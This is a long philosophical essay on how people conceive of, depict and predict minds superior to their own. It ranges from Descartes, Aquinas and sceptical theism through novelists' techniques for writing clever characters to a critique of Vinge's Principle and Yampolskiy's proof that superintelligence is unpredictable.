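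Descartes's own comparison suggests where his argument goes wrong. In *From Objection I (Caterus)*, an extract from his exchange with the Dutch priest Johannes Caterus, he asks where someone might have got the idea of a highly intricate machine. Perhaps she saw one, knew a great deal of mechanics, or was clever enough to invent it. The question is fair for an engineer who has the whole design in her head. But a child can think of "a machine more complicated than any clock" without having any of the design, so nobody needs to explain where the child got the intricacy. Descartes's argument requires the idea of God to be more like the engineer's idea than the child's. Yet he told Caterus that we can understand that God has no limits without grasping God, much as we see the sea without taking in all of it.

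Caterus had brought up the chiliagon, a figure with a thousand sides. People can picture it only confusedly, but they can reason about it exactly. The angles of any polygon with *n* sides and no dents add up to (*n* − 2) × 180 degrees, so those of a chiliagon add up to 179,640 degrees. The description of an all-knowing being also has exact consequences. If God knows every truth, then God knows that 9,991 is 97 times 103. But people can draw such conclusions only about truths they already know, and they learn nothing from them about how God knows those truths. Even less follows from "much wiser than I am", because it isn't a definition.

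Gassendi also doubted that enlarging a human quality produces anything like the divine one. He wrote that God's perfections resemble ours less than an elephant resembles a tick on its skin. Descartes agreed that God is not an enlarged man, but replied that Gassendi was the one imagining God that way, like someone who has never seen an elephant and pictures a huge tick.

### What "wise" means when people say it of God

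Thomas Aquinas addressed this problem in the thirteenth century in *The names of God*, Question 13 of his *Summa Theologiae* (published in English on the website New Advent). He asked whether a word such as "wise" has the same sense when people apply it to God as when they apply it to one another. He argued that it does not, because a man's wisdom is distinct from his power and his existence, while nothing in God is distinct in this way.

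But Aquinas also denied that the two senses are unrelated, as they are when "dog" names both an animal that barks and a kind of fish. If they were, nobody could learn about God by reasoning from the world, because every argument would switch between unrelated meanings of the same word. He thought people use such words by analogy. For example, they call an animal healthy, and they call a medicine healthy because it causes health in animals. The two senses are connected, but the medicine doesn't have the traits of a healthy animal. Similarly, Aquinas thought human wisdom comes from God and resembles its source imperfectly, so people can truly call God wise without comprehending what they are naming.

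Aquinas rejected a more cautious view, which he attributed to "Rabbi Moses", the Jewish philosopher Maimonides. On that view, "God lives" means only that God is not like a lifeless thing. Aquinas replied that people who say God lives mean more than this.

John Duns Scotus, writing about a generation later, thought analogy was not enough. He described the method much as the club player uses it. We take wisdom as we find it in people, remove its imperfections, and attribute the rest to God in the highest degree. He argued that this works only if something remains that applies in the same sense to people and God. Otherwise, we would have no concept of God at all.

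The same dispute could arise over the word "reasoning". If Scotus is right, some core of human reasoning, perhaps the avoidance of contradiction, carries over to any mind that reasons better than ours. If Aquinas is right, and the superior mind differs from ours as much as God's does, we can be confident that something in it corresponds to our reasoning, but we can't tell which features the two share.

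### Minds that do not reason step by step

Aquinas also described minds between God's and ours. Later in the *Summa Theologiae*, he says that an angel's knowledge is not "discursive". Discursive knowledge moves from one known thing to another, as human knowledge usually does. To find out whether 471 is divisible by 3, a person may recall that a number is divisible by 3 if its digits add up to a multiple of 3, then add 4, 7 and 1 to get 12, and conclude that 471 is divisible by 3. An angel who knew the rule and the number would see the conclusion in them immediately. Aquinas compared this to seeing an object and its image in a mirror at the same time. He called angels "intellectual" and humans merely "rational", and he attributed our need to reason to the weakness of our intellectual light.

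Aquinas held that angels know what a syllogism is and see how its conclusion follows, but never learn anything by working through one. He was answering the objection that a higher power can do whatever a lower one can, so angels should be able to work through a syllogism as humans do. In his view, angels also do not form judgements by attaching a predicate to a subject. When an angel grasps what a thing is, it grasps at once everything that belongs to that thing's nature.

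This is different from thinking quickly. Bostrom's fast brain emulation would still add the digits before it drew the conclusion, and speeding it up further would shorten the steps without removing them. People who received only the answers might not be able to tell an angel from a sufficiently fast reasoner. But a fast reasoner can make a mistake at one step or stop before the last, whereas an angel's thinking has no steps. Aquinas thought that even demons, who are fallen angels, are never wrong about a thing's natural properties. They can be wrong about what God may do beyond nature, as when a demon sees a dead man and assumes that he will not rise again.

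In *Of the Medium of the Angelic Knowledge*, another question from the same work, Aquinas argues that higher angels know things through fewer and more general forms than lower ones do. He finds a faint parallel in people, some of whom need a truth explained in every detail, while others with stronger minds grasp many things from a few.

Aquinas had no angels to observe and relied partly on authorities such as Augustine, so his account is not evidence that such minds exist. It does show that someone can describe a superior mind that differs from ours in how it thinks as well as in how much. He still started from a human quality, our ability to see some truths immediately, such as that a whole is greater than its part. He extended this ability to everything an angel naturally knows. If he had extended step-by-step reasoning instead, he would have arrived at a mind that performs enormous numbers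 of steps. The kind of mind that results depends largely on which human quality is extended, and the method of removing limits includes no rule for choosing one.

A person could not learn the steps of an angel's reasoning, because there would be none. She could perhaps construct and check her own argument for what the angel saw.

### Reasons an infant cannot see

Some modern philosophers use the distance between God's mind and ours to answer an argument against God's existence. William Rowe gave the argument its best-known form in 1979. In his example, lightning starts a fire in a distant forest, and the fire traps a fawn and burns it horribly. The fawn lies in agony for several days before it dies. Nobody can see any good that required this suffering, and Rowe inferred that there probably was none. An all-powerful and perfectly good being would have prevented such pointless suffering, so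 he concluded that such a being probably does not exist.

Stephen Wykstra (1984), in *The Humean Obstacle to Evidential Arguments from Suffering*, objected to the step from "we see no reason" to "there is no reason". He proposed a test called CORNEA, the Condition of Reasonable Epistemic Access. A person may claim that something appears to be so only if she can reasonably believe that she would probably notice a difference if it were not so. A doctor who sees no elephants in a room may say that it appears to be free of them, but if she sees no virus on a needle, she isn't entitled to say that the needle appears to be free of it, because an infected needle would look the same.

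To show that God's reasons are hard for us to detect, more like a virus than an elephant, Wykstra suggested that God is wiser than we are by about as much as an adult is wiser than a one-month-old baby. A baby who gets an injection feels the pain but would see no reason for it, whether or not the parents had one. Philosophers call this position sceptical theism because it combines belief in God with doubt about our ability to recognise God's reasons.

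The size of the gap matters a great deal. Suppose someone initially thinks the fawn's suffering is as likely to have a justifying reason as not, and then fails to see one. If she would have had a 90 per cent chance of missing the reason if there were one, her confidence that there is none should rise only from 50 to about 53 per cent. If she would have had only a 10 per cent chance of missing it, her confidence should rise to about 91 per cent.

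Some critics reject Wykstra's test itself. Justin McBrayer argues that good inductive evidence often fails such tests. In Ernest Sosa's well-known example, someone drops a bag of rubbish down a chute and believes it has reached the basement. Her belief seems reasonable, even though she would have noticed nothing if the bag had snagged on the way. Wykstra and Perrine, in *Foundations of skeptical theism*, defend the test against McBrayer's main counterexample. They also note that many critics accept the test and claim that arguments like Rowe's pass it.

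Rowe replied in this second way. He granted that God could foresee goods that we cannot, but it does not follow that we would fail to recognise them once they came about. Someone who could never have composed a symphony may still enjoy hearing it. A believer who adds that the goods lie in the distant future, or in another life, is defending a more specific claim than that God exists. In later work, Rowe used the comparison with parents against Wykstra. Loving parents stay with and comfort a child who must undergo painful treatment, especially if the child cannot understand why it hurts, but many people suffer terribly without any sense that God is with them.

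The comparison also depends on the infant's age. A parent can explain a vaccination to a five-year-old, who may still hate it but will know there is a reason. Wykstra's analogy makes it plausible that a far superior mind would have some reasons we cannot see, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that we should expect to miss nearly all of them, even after someone had tried to explain.

Critics also worry that sceptical theism implies that people know too little. If failing to see a reason for the fawn's agony is almost no evidence that there isn't one, a passer-by who could put the fawn out of its misery cannot tell whether doing so would prevent some greater good. Sceptical theists usually answer that people should act on the reasons they know, since nobody knows all the consequences of an action. That rule is reasonable, but the passer-by still wouldn't know whether her action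 would turn out for the best.

The same worry is harder to answer when it concerns deception. Erik Wielenberg has argued that if God may have unseen reasons to permit any suffering, God may also have unseen reasons to lie, and then believers cannot trust what they take God to have revealed. Hobbes raised a similar objection to Descartes. He observed that doctors do no wrong when they deceive patients for the sake of their health, nor do fathers when they deceive their children for their own good, and he asked whether it is always true that God cannot deceive us. Descartes answered that his argument allowed for many errors and ruled out only those that would show that God intended to deceive us. He was sure that God had no such intention because he believed that all deception comes from some defect. A sceptical theist who borrows this answer claims to know one thing a perfect mind would never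 have a reason to do, and then has to explain why we can't also know that such a mind would never have a reason to let a fawn burn.

### What a fully informed person would want

Removing the limits on a human quality can also produce a superior version of a particular person. Many philosophers think that what is good for a person depends on what she wants, but people often want things because they are ignorant or confused. Henry Sidgwick suggested in the nineteenth century that a person's good is what she would want if she could accurately foresee and fully imagine the consequences of every course of action open to her. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that it is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want her actual self to want. Philosophers call such accounts ideal-adviser theories.

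Railton's example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller with an upset stomach who craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would know this, and would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. Railton asks what this informed adviser would want for someone in Lonnie's position, which may differ from what he would want for himself, since he isn't ill.

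The theory gets harder to apply when the choice is between whole ways of life, because the adviser has to know what each would be like to live. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argued that no single person could know this about every life open to her. Part of what it is like to grow up in an Amish community is not having lived any other way, so an adviser who had lived as a New York banker could not experience Amish life as the Amish do. She might forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubted that someone who suddenly remembered hundreds of lives would be fit to judge between them. She would also have acquired different tastes in different lives, and the theory has no rule for choosing which tastes to judge by. She might even think of her actual, ignorant self as most people think of someone with severe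 brain damage, and conclude that this self would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that what people can appreciate depends on what they are like. A timid woman cannot learn what a daring life is like for a daring person from facts alone, because she would be frightened while living it. To appreciate every life, an ideal adviser would need a range of temperaments that no one person could combine. If we assume the adviser has whatever capacities she needs, she may no longer be a version of the woman she is advising, and the woman could fairly ask why a stranger's preferences should settle what is good for her.

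One reply is that an ideal adviser theory could be true even if nobody can picture the adviser. There is a shortest round trip through any twenty towns, whether or not anyone has worked it out, and a person's good might likewise be a fact she cannot discover. This answers the objection that we cannot imagine the adviser's standpoint. But Sobel and Rosati also suspect that no such standpoint exists, just as there is no largest whole number, and a theory cannot define someone's good by what she would want from a standpoint nobody could occupy.

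A defender of the theory can require the adviser to have only the information that bears on the choice at hand. Lonnie's adviser needs to know about dehydration, milk and clear fluids, but he doesn't need to have lived among the Amish. Many such advisers are possible people, and a doctor could tell Lonnie what his would recommend because she already knows what the adviser knows. But when a timid woman asks whether she should give up her job and go to sea, no doctor already knows what her adviser would need to know. That includes what the life would be like for the person she would become, so the objections apply again.

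## How writers create characters cleverer than themselves

A novelist could give the timid woman the adviser she needs, an old sea captain who listens to her, tells her to give up her job and go to sea, and turns out to be right. The novelist wouldn't have to know how life at sea affects timid people, because novelists decide what happens in their novels. Writers have used this freedom to create detectives, masterminds and supermen who seem to think better than their authors do. Some of these characters reason on the page in steps that readers can check, while readers have to take the author's word that the others are clever.

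### Showing reasoning and signalling it

In *Characters Who Are Smarter Than You Are*, an episode of the podcast Writing Excuses, the novelists Mary Robinette Kowal, Dan Wells, Amal El-Mohtar and Howard Tayler compared their methods. When Kowal doesn't know how a character will get out of a room, she often gives him her own indecision and brainstorms in his voice. He might reason that one door has killer bees behind it and another has someone with a drill, but the third opens onto a balcony, where he can escape by hang-glider. Later in the book, she brainstorms off the page and lets him jump straight to the answer, because readers who have watched him think once assume he has done it again. Wells also writes such scenes, then cuts all but the key steps.

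Kowal used a different method in *The Calculating Stars*, whose heroine, Elma, is a mathematician. Kowal has dyscalculia and finds arithmetic almost impossible. She established early that Elma does sums in her head, and had every other character treat this as a fact. After that, she could give Elma's conclusions without showing the working. She compares this to writing a system of magic. El-Mohtar had read little spy fiction when she was co-writing a novella about duelling time-travelling spies. She made her spy constantly confident of her own brilliance.

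The escape scene shows reasoning, while Elma's admirers and the spy's confidence only signal it. One way to tell the difference is to imagine changing the problem. The author can replace an equation that makes a roomful of engineers gasp without changing their reaction, but has to rewrite the escape if the bees move to the balcony.

Signalling that a character is clever is easy, but it leads readers to expect a demonstration. Wells compares the clever character to the monster in a horror film, which disappoints the audience if it appears and isn't horrible. Kowal met this expectation in a scene where Elma explains a formula to Congress. She took the formula from Wernher von Braun's plans for a flight to Mars and let Elma get through about a sixteenth of it, while some very capable people failed to follow. The reasoning was real and was beyond Kowal, but most readers would take from the scene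 that Congress couldn't keep up.

### What the author has and the character lacks

Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of Vinge's Law, authors cannot write characters much cleverer than themselves, but he also wrote a guide to getting round this limit. He published it on Tumblr, and the forum user katydee linked to it in *Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters* (2014), soon after he finished it. According to a commenter there, the web novelist Wildbow read the guide and replied that he just does what feels natural. Arbital summarises three of the guide's devices. The author can plant useful resources in earlier chapters, choose only puzzles that the character can solve, and decide that a plan which merely seems good will work.

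All three depend on the author having more time than the character. In Wells's novel *Bluescreen*, the heroine is caught in a gunfight between two gangs. She is a gamer and hacker with no combat skills, and Wells didn't want her to pick up a gun. After thinking about it for a couple of days, he remembered that everyone in this world has a computer in their head and sees pop-up advertisements in their field of vision. His heroine thinks of this in seconds and floods the gangs with advertisements until they can't see to shoot. If Wells spent twelve hours on the problem and she spends ten seconds, she is more than 4,000 times as fast as he is. Larry Niven thought writers could manage this kind of superiority.

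Wells had already planted the advertisements, but an author who needs a resource in chapter twenty can also go back and add it to chapter three. The character then seems to have noticed something that was always there.

The author's choice of puzzles matters just as much. A real doctor has to treat whoever comes in, including patients whose illness she can't identify. A fictional doctor who diagnoses ten patients out of ten may have an author who gave up on thirty other cases that readers never see.

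Of the three powers, the power to decide that a plan succeeds helps the author most. Suppose a mastermind's plan has six steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of working, and every step must work. The whole plan has a 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent, chance of success, so in real life about three in four such masterminds would fail. In a novel, the plan works because the author wants it to, and the mastermind appears to have foreseen everything. Readers could reasonably ask whether blinded gunmen would stop shooting or shoot more wildly, but Wells was entitled to choose the outcome.

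An author can also borrow expertise from other people. Kowal leaves blanks in her manuscripts for experts, including astronauts she knows, to fill in. The finished character combines the knowledge of several people, which makes her a modest example of the collective superiority that Bostrom described. The author's extra time makes the character fast, and planting and decrees make her look far-sighted. But the author or an adviser first had to think every thought the character has on the page. Yudkowsky grants that an author can sometimes get out more intelligence than she put in as labour, but he adds, "You cannot get something for nothing." He accuses Hollywood of trying to do so by depicting genius in ways that require no thinking.

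### The same puzzle from both ends

Suppose an author plans a mystery set in 1932. She begins with the answer: Miss Orme, a guest at a country house, has stolen a letter, and the detective will catch her because she can read Braille with her fingers. The author asks what this skill lets Miss Orme do that other people can't, and realises that she can read in the dark. So the theft should happen in the dark, and the thief should have to read to commit it. The author gives Sir Hugh, the host, a box of sixty letters that a blind composer wrote in Braille, only one of which is worth stealing. A storm cuts off the electricity from ten until eleven, and in that hour the letter disappears. To rule out candles, the author adds a groom who sits up with a sick horse across the yard, facing the library's only window, and sees no light there.

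She shows the plan to her sister, who objects that a thief could have noted the letter's place in the box that afternoon. The author adds a grandson who knocks the box over at tea, and Sir Hugh puts the letters back in no particular order. She still needs a way for the detective to learn of Miss Orme's skill. She returns to chapter two, where the guests arrive by car after dark, and puts a large book in Miss Orme's lap, with her hand on the open page. When the car stops, Miss Orme says it's a pity to stop just as the story was getting good, and everyone laughs. The author spends three weeks working all this out.

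Inspector Vale, who shared the car with the other guests the day before, arrives at midnight. Sir Hugh tells him about the storm, the groom and the grandson. Vale takes a letter from the box, switches off the lamp and runs his thumb across the page. Ten seconds later, he asks Miss Orme how her book ended.

He then explains his reasoning. The thief took the one valuable letter out of sixty, which would have been a remarkable guess. She couldn't have known where it was, because the boy had upset the box. She couldn't have read it by eye, because the groom would have seen a light. So she read it with her fingers, and one guest had been reading in an unlit car.

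Vale reasons from the darkness to the skill and from the skill to Miss Orme. The author worked in the opposite direction and never had to solve the case. She might do badly with a case somebody else had built. Ted Chiang, whose stories about superior minds appear later in this section, also doesn't begin drafting until he knows the ending, as he says in Electric Literature's *Ted Chiang Uses Science to Illuminate the Human Condition*.

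### Why checking is easier than finding

Readers who failed to suspect Miss Orme can still see that Vale is right. Suppose the early chapters contain forty details that might matter, and the solution depends on four of them: the spilt box, the dark window, the Braille and the book in the car. There are 91,390 ways to choose four details from forty. A reader who tested one set a minute, around the clock, would need about nine weeks to test them all, but only a minute to test the right four once Vale names them.

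No good detective would try every set of details, since most combinations are obviously useless. Knowing which ones to ignore is a large part of a detective's skill. The author did not have to search, because she put the four details in herself and then added thirty-six others to hide them.

Arithmetic has the same imbalance. Multiplying 97 by 103 is much easier than finding the factors of 9,991. Mathematicians still don't know whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve (the P versus NP question), but people who solve puzzles are familiar with the difference.

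A character can therefore produce a solution that the author couldn't have found in the character's place, but that both author and readers can recognise as good. In the terms of the chess game, this is access to reasoning once it has been shown, and fair detective stories offer it more reliably than any other kind of access. Wells gives an example from Arthur Conan Doyle's "The Red-Headed League". Sherlock Holmes asks a pawnbroker's assistant the way to the Strand, then tells Watson that he only wanted to see the knees of the man's trousers. They were dirty because the man had been digging a tunnel into the building next door. Readers who missed the point can go back and confirm that Doyle gave them what they needed.

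Readers can easily check that the solution fits, but checking that nothing else fits can require a search as long as the original one. Vale's case, for example, doesn't rule out that the thief carried the box into a windowless passage and lit a match there, where no groom would have seen her. The author can rule this out by bolting the box to a desk, and if her sister finds another possibility, she can rule that out too.

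In an afterword quoted in *larry niven on science fiction mysteries* (Kirtley, 2009), Niven describes the promise that makes such puzzles fair. Science fiction seems to allow anything, so readers might suspect time travel, or an alien whose motives are beyond human understanding. Niven assures them that if an X-ray laser is involved, he will say so, and "If I haven't mentioned an invisible man, there isn't one." Because readers can treat whatever the author leaves out as absent, a fictional detective can look brilliant without thinking of possibilities that nobody has mentioned. That ability is much of a real investigator's skill, since real cases come with no such promise.

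### Keeping the superior mind out of sight

Some writers avoid the problem by keeping readers out of the superior mind. Chiang traced the habit's origins in a 2025 Literary Hub essay on J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), which he says critics generally regard as the first novel about superhuman intelligence. Europeans had long placed angels above humans on a fixed scale of being, but nobody expected humans to become angels. Chiang thinks writers could conceive of someone more than human but not supernatural only after Darwin, when most people imagined evolution as a line with humanity somewhere along it.

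Beresford's superior mind is Victor Stott, the son of a famous cricketer. His father wanted a boy without habits, whom he could teach to bowl from the cradle, but Victor is a genius with an enormous head. The narrator is an unnamed journalist, who can report what Victor does and how people react without being expected to know what Victor is thinking. In a scene William Shaw quotes in his Strange Horizons review, Victor is sitting in his father's chair. His father orders him out, raises his arms and takes a step forward, then shuffles away while the child merely looks at him. Readers see Victor's effect on his father but not how he thinks. Shaw takes the parents' failures more seriously than the boy's powers, and considers neglect the real horror of the book.

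Making the superior mind a child also helps, because readers judge a child against other children. A seven-year-old who reasons as well as a clever adult is astonishing, and any clever adult can write him. The difficulty returns when the child grows up. Victor dies before he can do much, and Chiang found similar endings in later fiction. In Edmond Hamilton's "The Man Who Evolved" and John Taine's *Seeds of Life*, men with superhuman minds plan to conquer humanity, but each dies or degenerates before he can act.

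In Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935), also narrated by a journalist, the genius lives longer. Victor ignores a wealthy landowner's warning that ignorant people may use force against him, whereas John learns to fight after meeting a bully. Later John interviews an industrialist and decides that money is the best route to independence. Chiang thinks these practical steps let Stapledon explore questions that Beresford couldn't reach. But an ordinary ambitious person might take the same steps. When John finds others like himself, they have mostly been hiding, which explains why nobody has noticed their abilities. In the end, he and his companions choose to die rather than fight the rest of the world.

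Both authors do report a few of their prodigies' conclusions, which tend to be the least convincing parts. After talking to Victor, the landowner decides that people who know everything will have no reason to act, so perfect knowledge would bring "the peace of death". Chiang doesn't believe this and doubts that any scientist does. At five, John announces that he has finished mathematics and knows all there is in it, which reflects a five-year-old's confidence, or perhaps Stapledon's idea of mathematics. It is hard to see what finishing the subject would mean, because four years before the novel came out, Kurt Gödel had proved that no consistent set of axioms that a machine could list would settle every question of arithmetic.

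### Trying to write from inside

Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, which began as a short story in 1959 and became a novel in 1966, is narrated by its genius. Charlie Gordon, a man with an intellectual disability, tells the story in progress reports about an operation that temporarily raises his intelligence far above normal. In the early reports, he can barely spell, and he doesn't realize, as readers do, that the workmates he calls friends are making fun of him. To portray a mind less capable than his own in these reports, Keyes had to leave things out rather than add them.

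Once Charlie has overtaken everyone around him, Keyes needs other methods. *The Rat Race* (2024), an essay by Ryan Berger in Reactor, describes a scene in which Charlie interrupts Professor Nemur, who is explaining the biology of Charlie's original condition. Charlie asks about Rahajamati's new theory of enzyme fusion, in the *Hindu Journal of Psychopathology*. The scientists have never heard of it, because no one has translated the article into English. Charlie is furious and decides that they are frauds. Keyes could write this without a theory of enzymes, because he needed to know only that scientists overlook work in languages they can't read. Charlie's advantage in the scene is that he has read more, and a person with enough time and dictionaries could have read the same work.

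In Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, Charlie's greatest discovery is that his own intelligence will fade, and that the greater the artificial gain, the faster the decline. Keyes states this conclusion but leaves out the technical argument. As the decline sets in, Charlie picks up *Paradise Lost*, which he remembers admiring, and can't understand it. The novel is most informative in passages like this, where the same person has had both greater and lesser ability. It convincingly depicts what gaining and losing intelligence might be like, and it shows Charlie's choices and their results. But when he is at his peak, the steps of his reasoning are either ordinary or missing.

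Chiang's "Understand" (1991) depicts a greater intelligence. Its narrator, Leon Greco, nearly drowns under ice, and doctors treat his brain damage with a drug called hormone K. His mind improves with each dose until he can watch his own thoughts form and write equations that describe them. He narrates in the first person throughout, so the story seems to offer both his experience and the steps of his reasoning.

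The story does show some of the steps in Greco's reasoning. When the CIA hunts him, he plants a program in a government computer to replace his photograph whenever anyone asks for it. Then he tells his pursuers what he has done. He expects them to think he couldn't resist boasting, and to waste effort trying to exploit an arrogance he is only pretending to have. The trick is clever and readers can follow it, but a good human spy might play it too.

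The more advanced passages instead leave out the characters' best ideas. When Greco meets Reynolds, another man whom the drug has enhanced, Reynolds speaks five words that sum up a revolutionary insight in sociology. Greco replies with seven. The first four describe how his own version of the insight differs, and the last three state a consequence. Chiang tells readers what the words accomplish but never quotes them. Before the meeting, each man has considered and dismissed poisoned doorknobs and an attack by military satellite, because the other would have thought of them. Greco says that whatever neither of them could predict will decide the fight. Chiang names only the plans the men reject, so he can leave the better ones to the imagination.

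A critic writes in *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand* that "Greco never says a thing that Chiang could not have." The story includes none of Greco's mathematics and no lines from the long poem he is writing. Greco does mention that he invents words by putting them through the declensions of another language, but the critic observes that James Joyce was already doing this in *Finnegans Wake*. The critic thinks that printing a few pages of gibberish as Greco's private notes would have been out of character for Greco, because he is addressing ordinary people and would be clever enough to make himself understood. Those pages would also have been no evidence of his intelligence, since anybody can write gibberish.

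Greco also describes vast patterns falling into place and emotions beyond the normal human range. Most readers have felt a difficult idea suddenly make sense, and Chiang invites them to imagine that feeling enlarged and made permanent. He is skillfully using Hume's method of augmenting a human quality. A superior mind may be like this, but readers' sense that it must be comes from their own smaller insights.

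*Golem XIV*, by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, is about the gap between minds. Its title character, a computer that the American military builds to plan wars, loses interest in war and lectures to scientists instead. In its first lecture, which Lem published in 1973, Golem argues that organisms are only the genetic code's means of copying itself, and that people have this backwards when they think the code exists to build organisms. Golem also considers life's earliest achievements, such as photosynthesis, finer engineering than muscles or brains.

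Readers can follow the steps of the lecture's argument, which was striking in 1973. But Lem thought of it, and Richard Dawkins made a similar idea famous three years later in *The Selfish Gene*. The reasoning shown in the lecture is that of a very good human essayist.

Golem's answer is that it simplifies whatever it tells people. In a later lecture, it describes minds as separated by zones of silence, and a mind that crosses one can no longer talk to those it leaves behind. Another machine, Honest Annie, has already gone further than Golem and doesn't speak to humans at all. Eventually Golem stops speaking too, and in an afterword one of the scientists can't tell whether it has broken down or moved on. Lem never shows Golem's experience or private reasoning, and he leaves even its final choice uncertain. The book is more open than "Understand" about what it leaves out. That openness also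 makes Golem's superiority harder to challenge, because if everything Golem says is a simplification, no ordinary remark can count against that superiority.

### What readers could learn

James Wallace Harris, a blogger at Classics of Science Fiction, thinks critics have taken Campbell's verdict on Vinge's story too seriously. He argued in 2025 that writers can describe things they haven't experienced, since Campbell published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed. Harris wants writers to start from differences that already exist between people. Some people have extraordinary memories, and the artist Stephen Wiltshire can draw a city in detail after one helicopter ride. A writer can strengthen such traits slightly and ask what would follow.

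Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain*, one of his examples, does this with sleep. Genetic engineers create people who don't need sleep and use the extra hours to study and work. Over forty years, someone who is awake twenty-four hours a day instead of sixteen gains the equivalent of another twenty years of ordinary waking life. The consequences for schools, jobs and envy provide enough material for a novel, and a reader can judge whether Kress's account of them is plausible.

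The comparison with space travel is less persuasive. An author can write about a trip to the Moon without working out the trajectory, just as Keyes can write about a discovery without proving it. This can make good fiction, but it gives the reader the result without the reasoning. Extrapolating from human differences is also most reliable when both minds being compared are human. A writer who knows a brilliant physicist can notice how she dismisses most approaches to a problem before anyone else has started, and can give a character the same habit. For a character cleverer than anyone who has ever lived, the writer has nobody to observe. Harris concludes that no trait will emerge that we lack precursors for now. That may be true of the next few steps in human evolution, but it isn't a reason to expect the same of every superior mind.

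Writing fiction can at least show an author what she has been taking for granted. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky recalls that in 2002 he still imagined superior minds as improvements on the human design, much as someone who doesn't understand flight might insist that a flying machine needs feathers. He says, with some embarrassment, that a science fiction story he was trying to write finally broke the habit. Trying to write a convincing inhuman mind exposed a human assumption he had not noticed while theorising.

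Chiang told Boing Boing (2010) that philosophers' thought experiments often sound a lot like science fiction, and that the genre is well suited to asking how we know what we think we know. If philosophers can learn from imaginary cases, perhaps readers of science fiction can too.

In *Imagining and Knowing* (2020), the philosopher Gregory Currie argues that people are far too confident that novels teach them how minds work. A psychologist who makes a claim about motives has to produce evidence, and her rivals will try to refute the claim, but a novelist faces no such test. Readers praise characters for being vivid and convincing, but such characters can still give a false picture of the mind. Currie also doubts that comparing novels to thought experiments helps much. A philosopher's example is usually a few lines long, so others can see what it assumes and change one detail at a time, whereas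 a novel surrounds its assumptions with hundreds of pages of plot and style.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin has defended fiction by comparing it to laboratory work. A chemist purifies a substance so that its properties show up clearly, even though it rarely occurs pure in nature. In Elgin's view, a novelist similarly arranges events so that some feature of human life stands out. Readers can then look for that feature in people they know and confirm or reject what the novel suggests, so the novel doesn't have to prove anything by itself.

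Elgin's reply works well for the early chapters of *Flowers for Algernon*. A reader who has watched Charlie mistake mockery for friendship may notice the same thing happening at work, or realise that it once happened to her. The reply also works for a detective's argument, which she can check without knowing any detectives. But she has nothing to compare Greco's wordless negotiations with. She knows that Chiang found them convincing enough to publish and that she found them exciting to read, but neither she nor Chiang has the intelligence Greco is supposed to have.

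## Why exact prediction seems to require equal intelligence

Suppose a reader of "Understand" claimed to know exactly what Greco would do in any situation. Her friends could bring her their hardest problems and ask what he would do about them. If her claim were true, her answers would be as good as his. So a reader who isn't as clever as Greco can't know everything he would do.

Vinge's Principle is that nobody can exactly predict the actions of an agent smarter than themselves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies this to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. So a person who plays worse than Deep Blue can't predict all its moves. Programmers who write a chess program stronger than themselves lose the ability to predict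 its exact moves unaided, even as they become surer that it will win. Arbital calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty.

On this argument, a predictor needs equal ability, but equal ability may not be enough. Two club players of the same strength often surprise each other, because many positions offer several good moves. Something can also be unpredictable without being clever. Dice are unpredictable, and Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes an AI that is less competent than people overall but still surprises them, because it searches among options they find hard to consider.

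### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, extended the copying argument from chess programs to any superintelligence. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, set out to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its ultimate goals. He argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
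2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.

The supposition in step 1 has to cover every decision. The club player predicted one of the grandmaster's rook moves without becoming a grandmaster, and that involves no contradiction. The title of Yampolskiy's later journal version includes "Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent", according to the reference list of *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021). But even if no one can predict all of an agent's actions, someone might still be able to predict ninety-nine in a hundred.

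Step 2 assumes that whoever can predict a decision can also make it. This holds only if the prediction comes in time to be useful and covers the situations the predictor herself will face. Suppose the grandmaster's coach tells the club player the first fifteen moves the grandmaster has memorised for Saturday's game. She can now predict those moves perfectly, but they won't help her on Sunday against an opponent who plays something else. To play as well as the grandmaster, she would have to know what he would do in any position she faced.

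Step 3 measures intelligence by decisions alone. A person could reproduce Deep Blue's moves with pencil and paper, as a comment below Arbital's entry points out. If intelligence includes speed or efficiency, this person makes Deep Blue's decisions without being as intelligent as Deep Blue, and step 3 is false. If only the decisions matter, a patient person with enough paper is as good at chess as Deep Blue, and Deep Blue isn't smarter than every person. Either way, the proof doesn't rule out slow prediction.

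The definition in step 4 compares the superintelligence with people, but it isn't clear which tools those people may use. A system that is smarter than any person isn't necessarily smarter than a person who has a second copy of the system.

With these gaps filled, the proof supports only the narrower conclusion that no unaided person who has to keep up with a superintelligence can know what it would do in every situation she might face herself. An author therefore couldn't write down everything such a mind would do, but that doesn't make the mind unknowable. Yampolskiy accepts that people may still predict its actions statistically and do better than chance.

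### What a weaker player can predict

Extra time can in principle help a great deal in predicting a faster mind, but the amount needed is often impractical. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. A person who checked one position a minute, without sleeping, would need about 68,000 years to check as many. Extra time would be much more useful to a weaker chess program on a modern laptop, or to a person trying to predict a mind only ten times faster than her own.

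A copy of a program can predict exactly what the program will do, provided that it receives the same inputs and the program makes no random choices. Deep Blue's programmers could have predicted its next move by running a second Deep Blue on the same position. Arbital's version of the principle allows for this, since it concerns people predicting "without machine aid". The second machine plays as well as the first, so the prediction still comes from something equally capable. If a program acts in the world rather than on a chessboard, its copy would need the same observations, including those of events that haven't happened yet when someone asks for the prediction.

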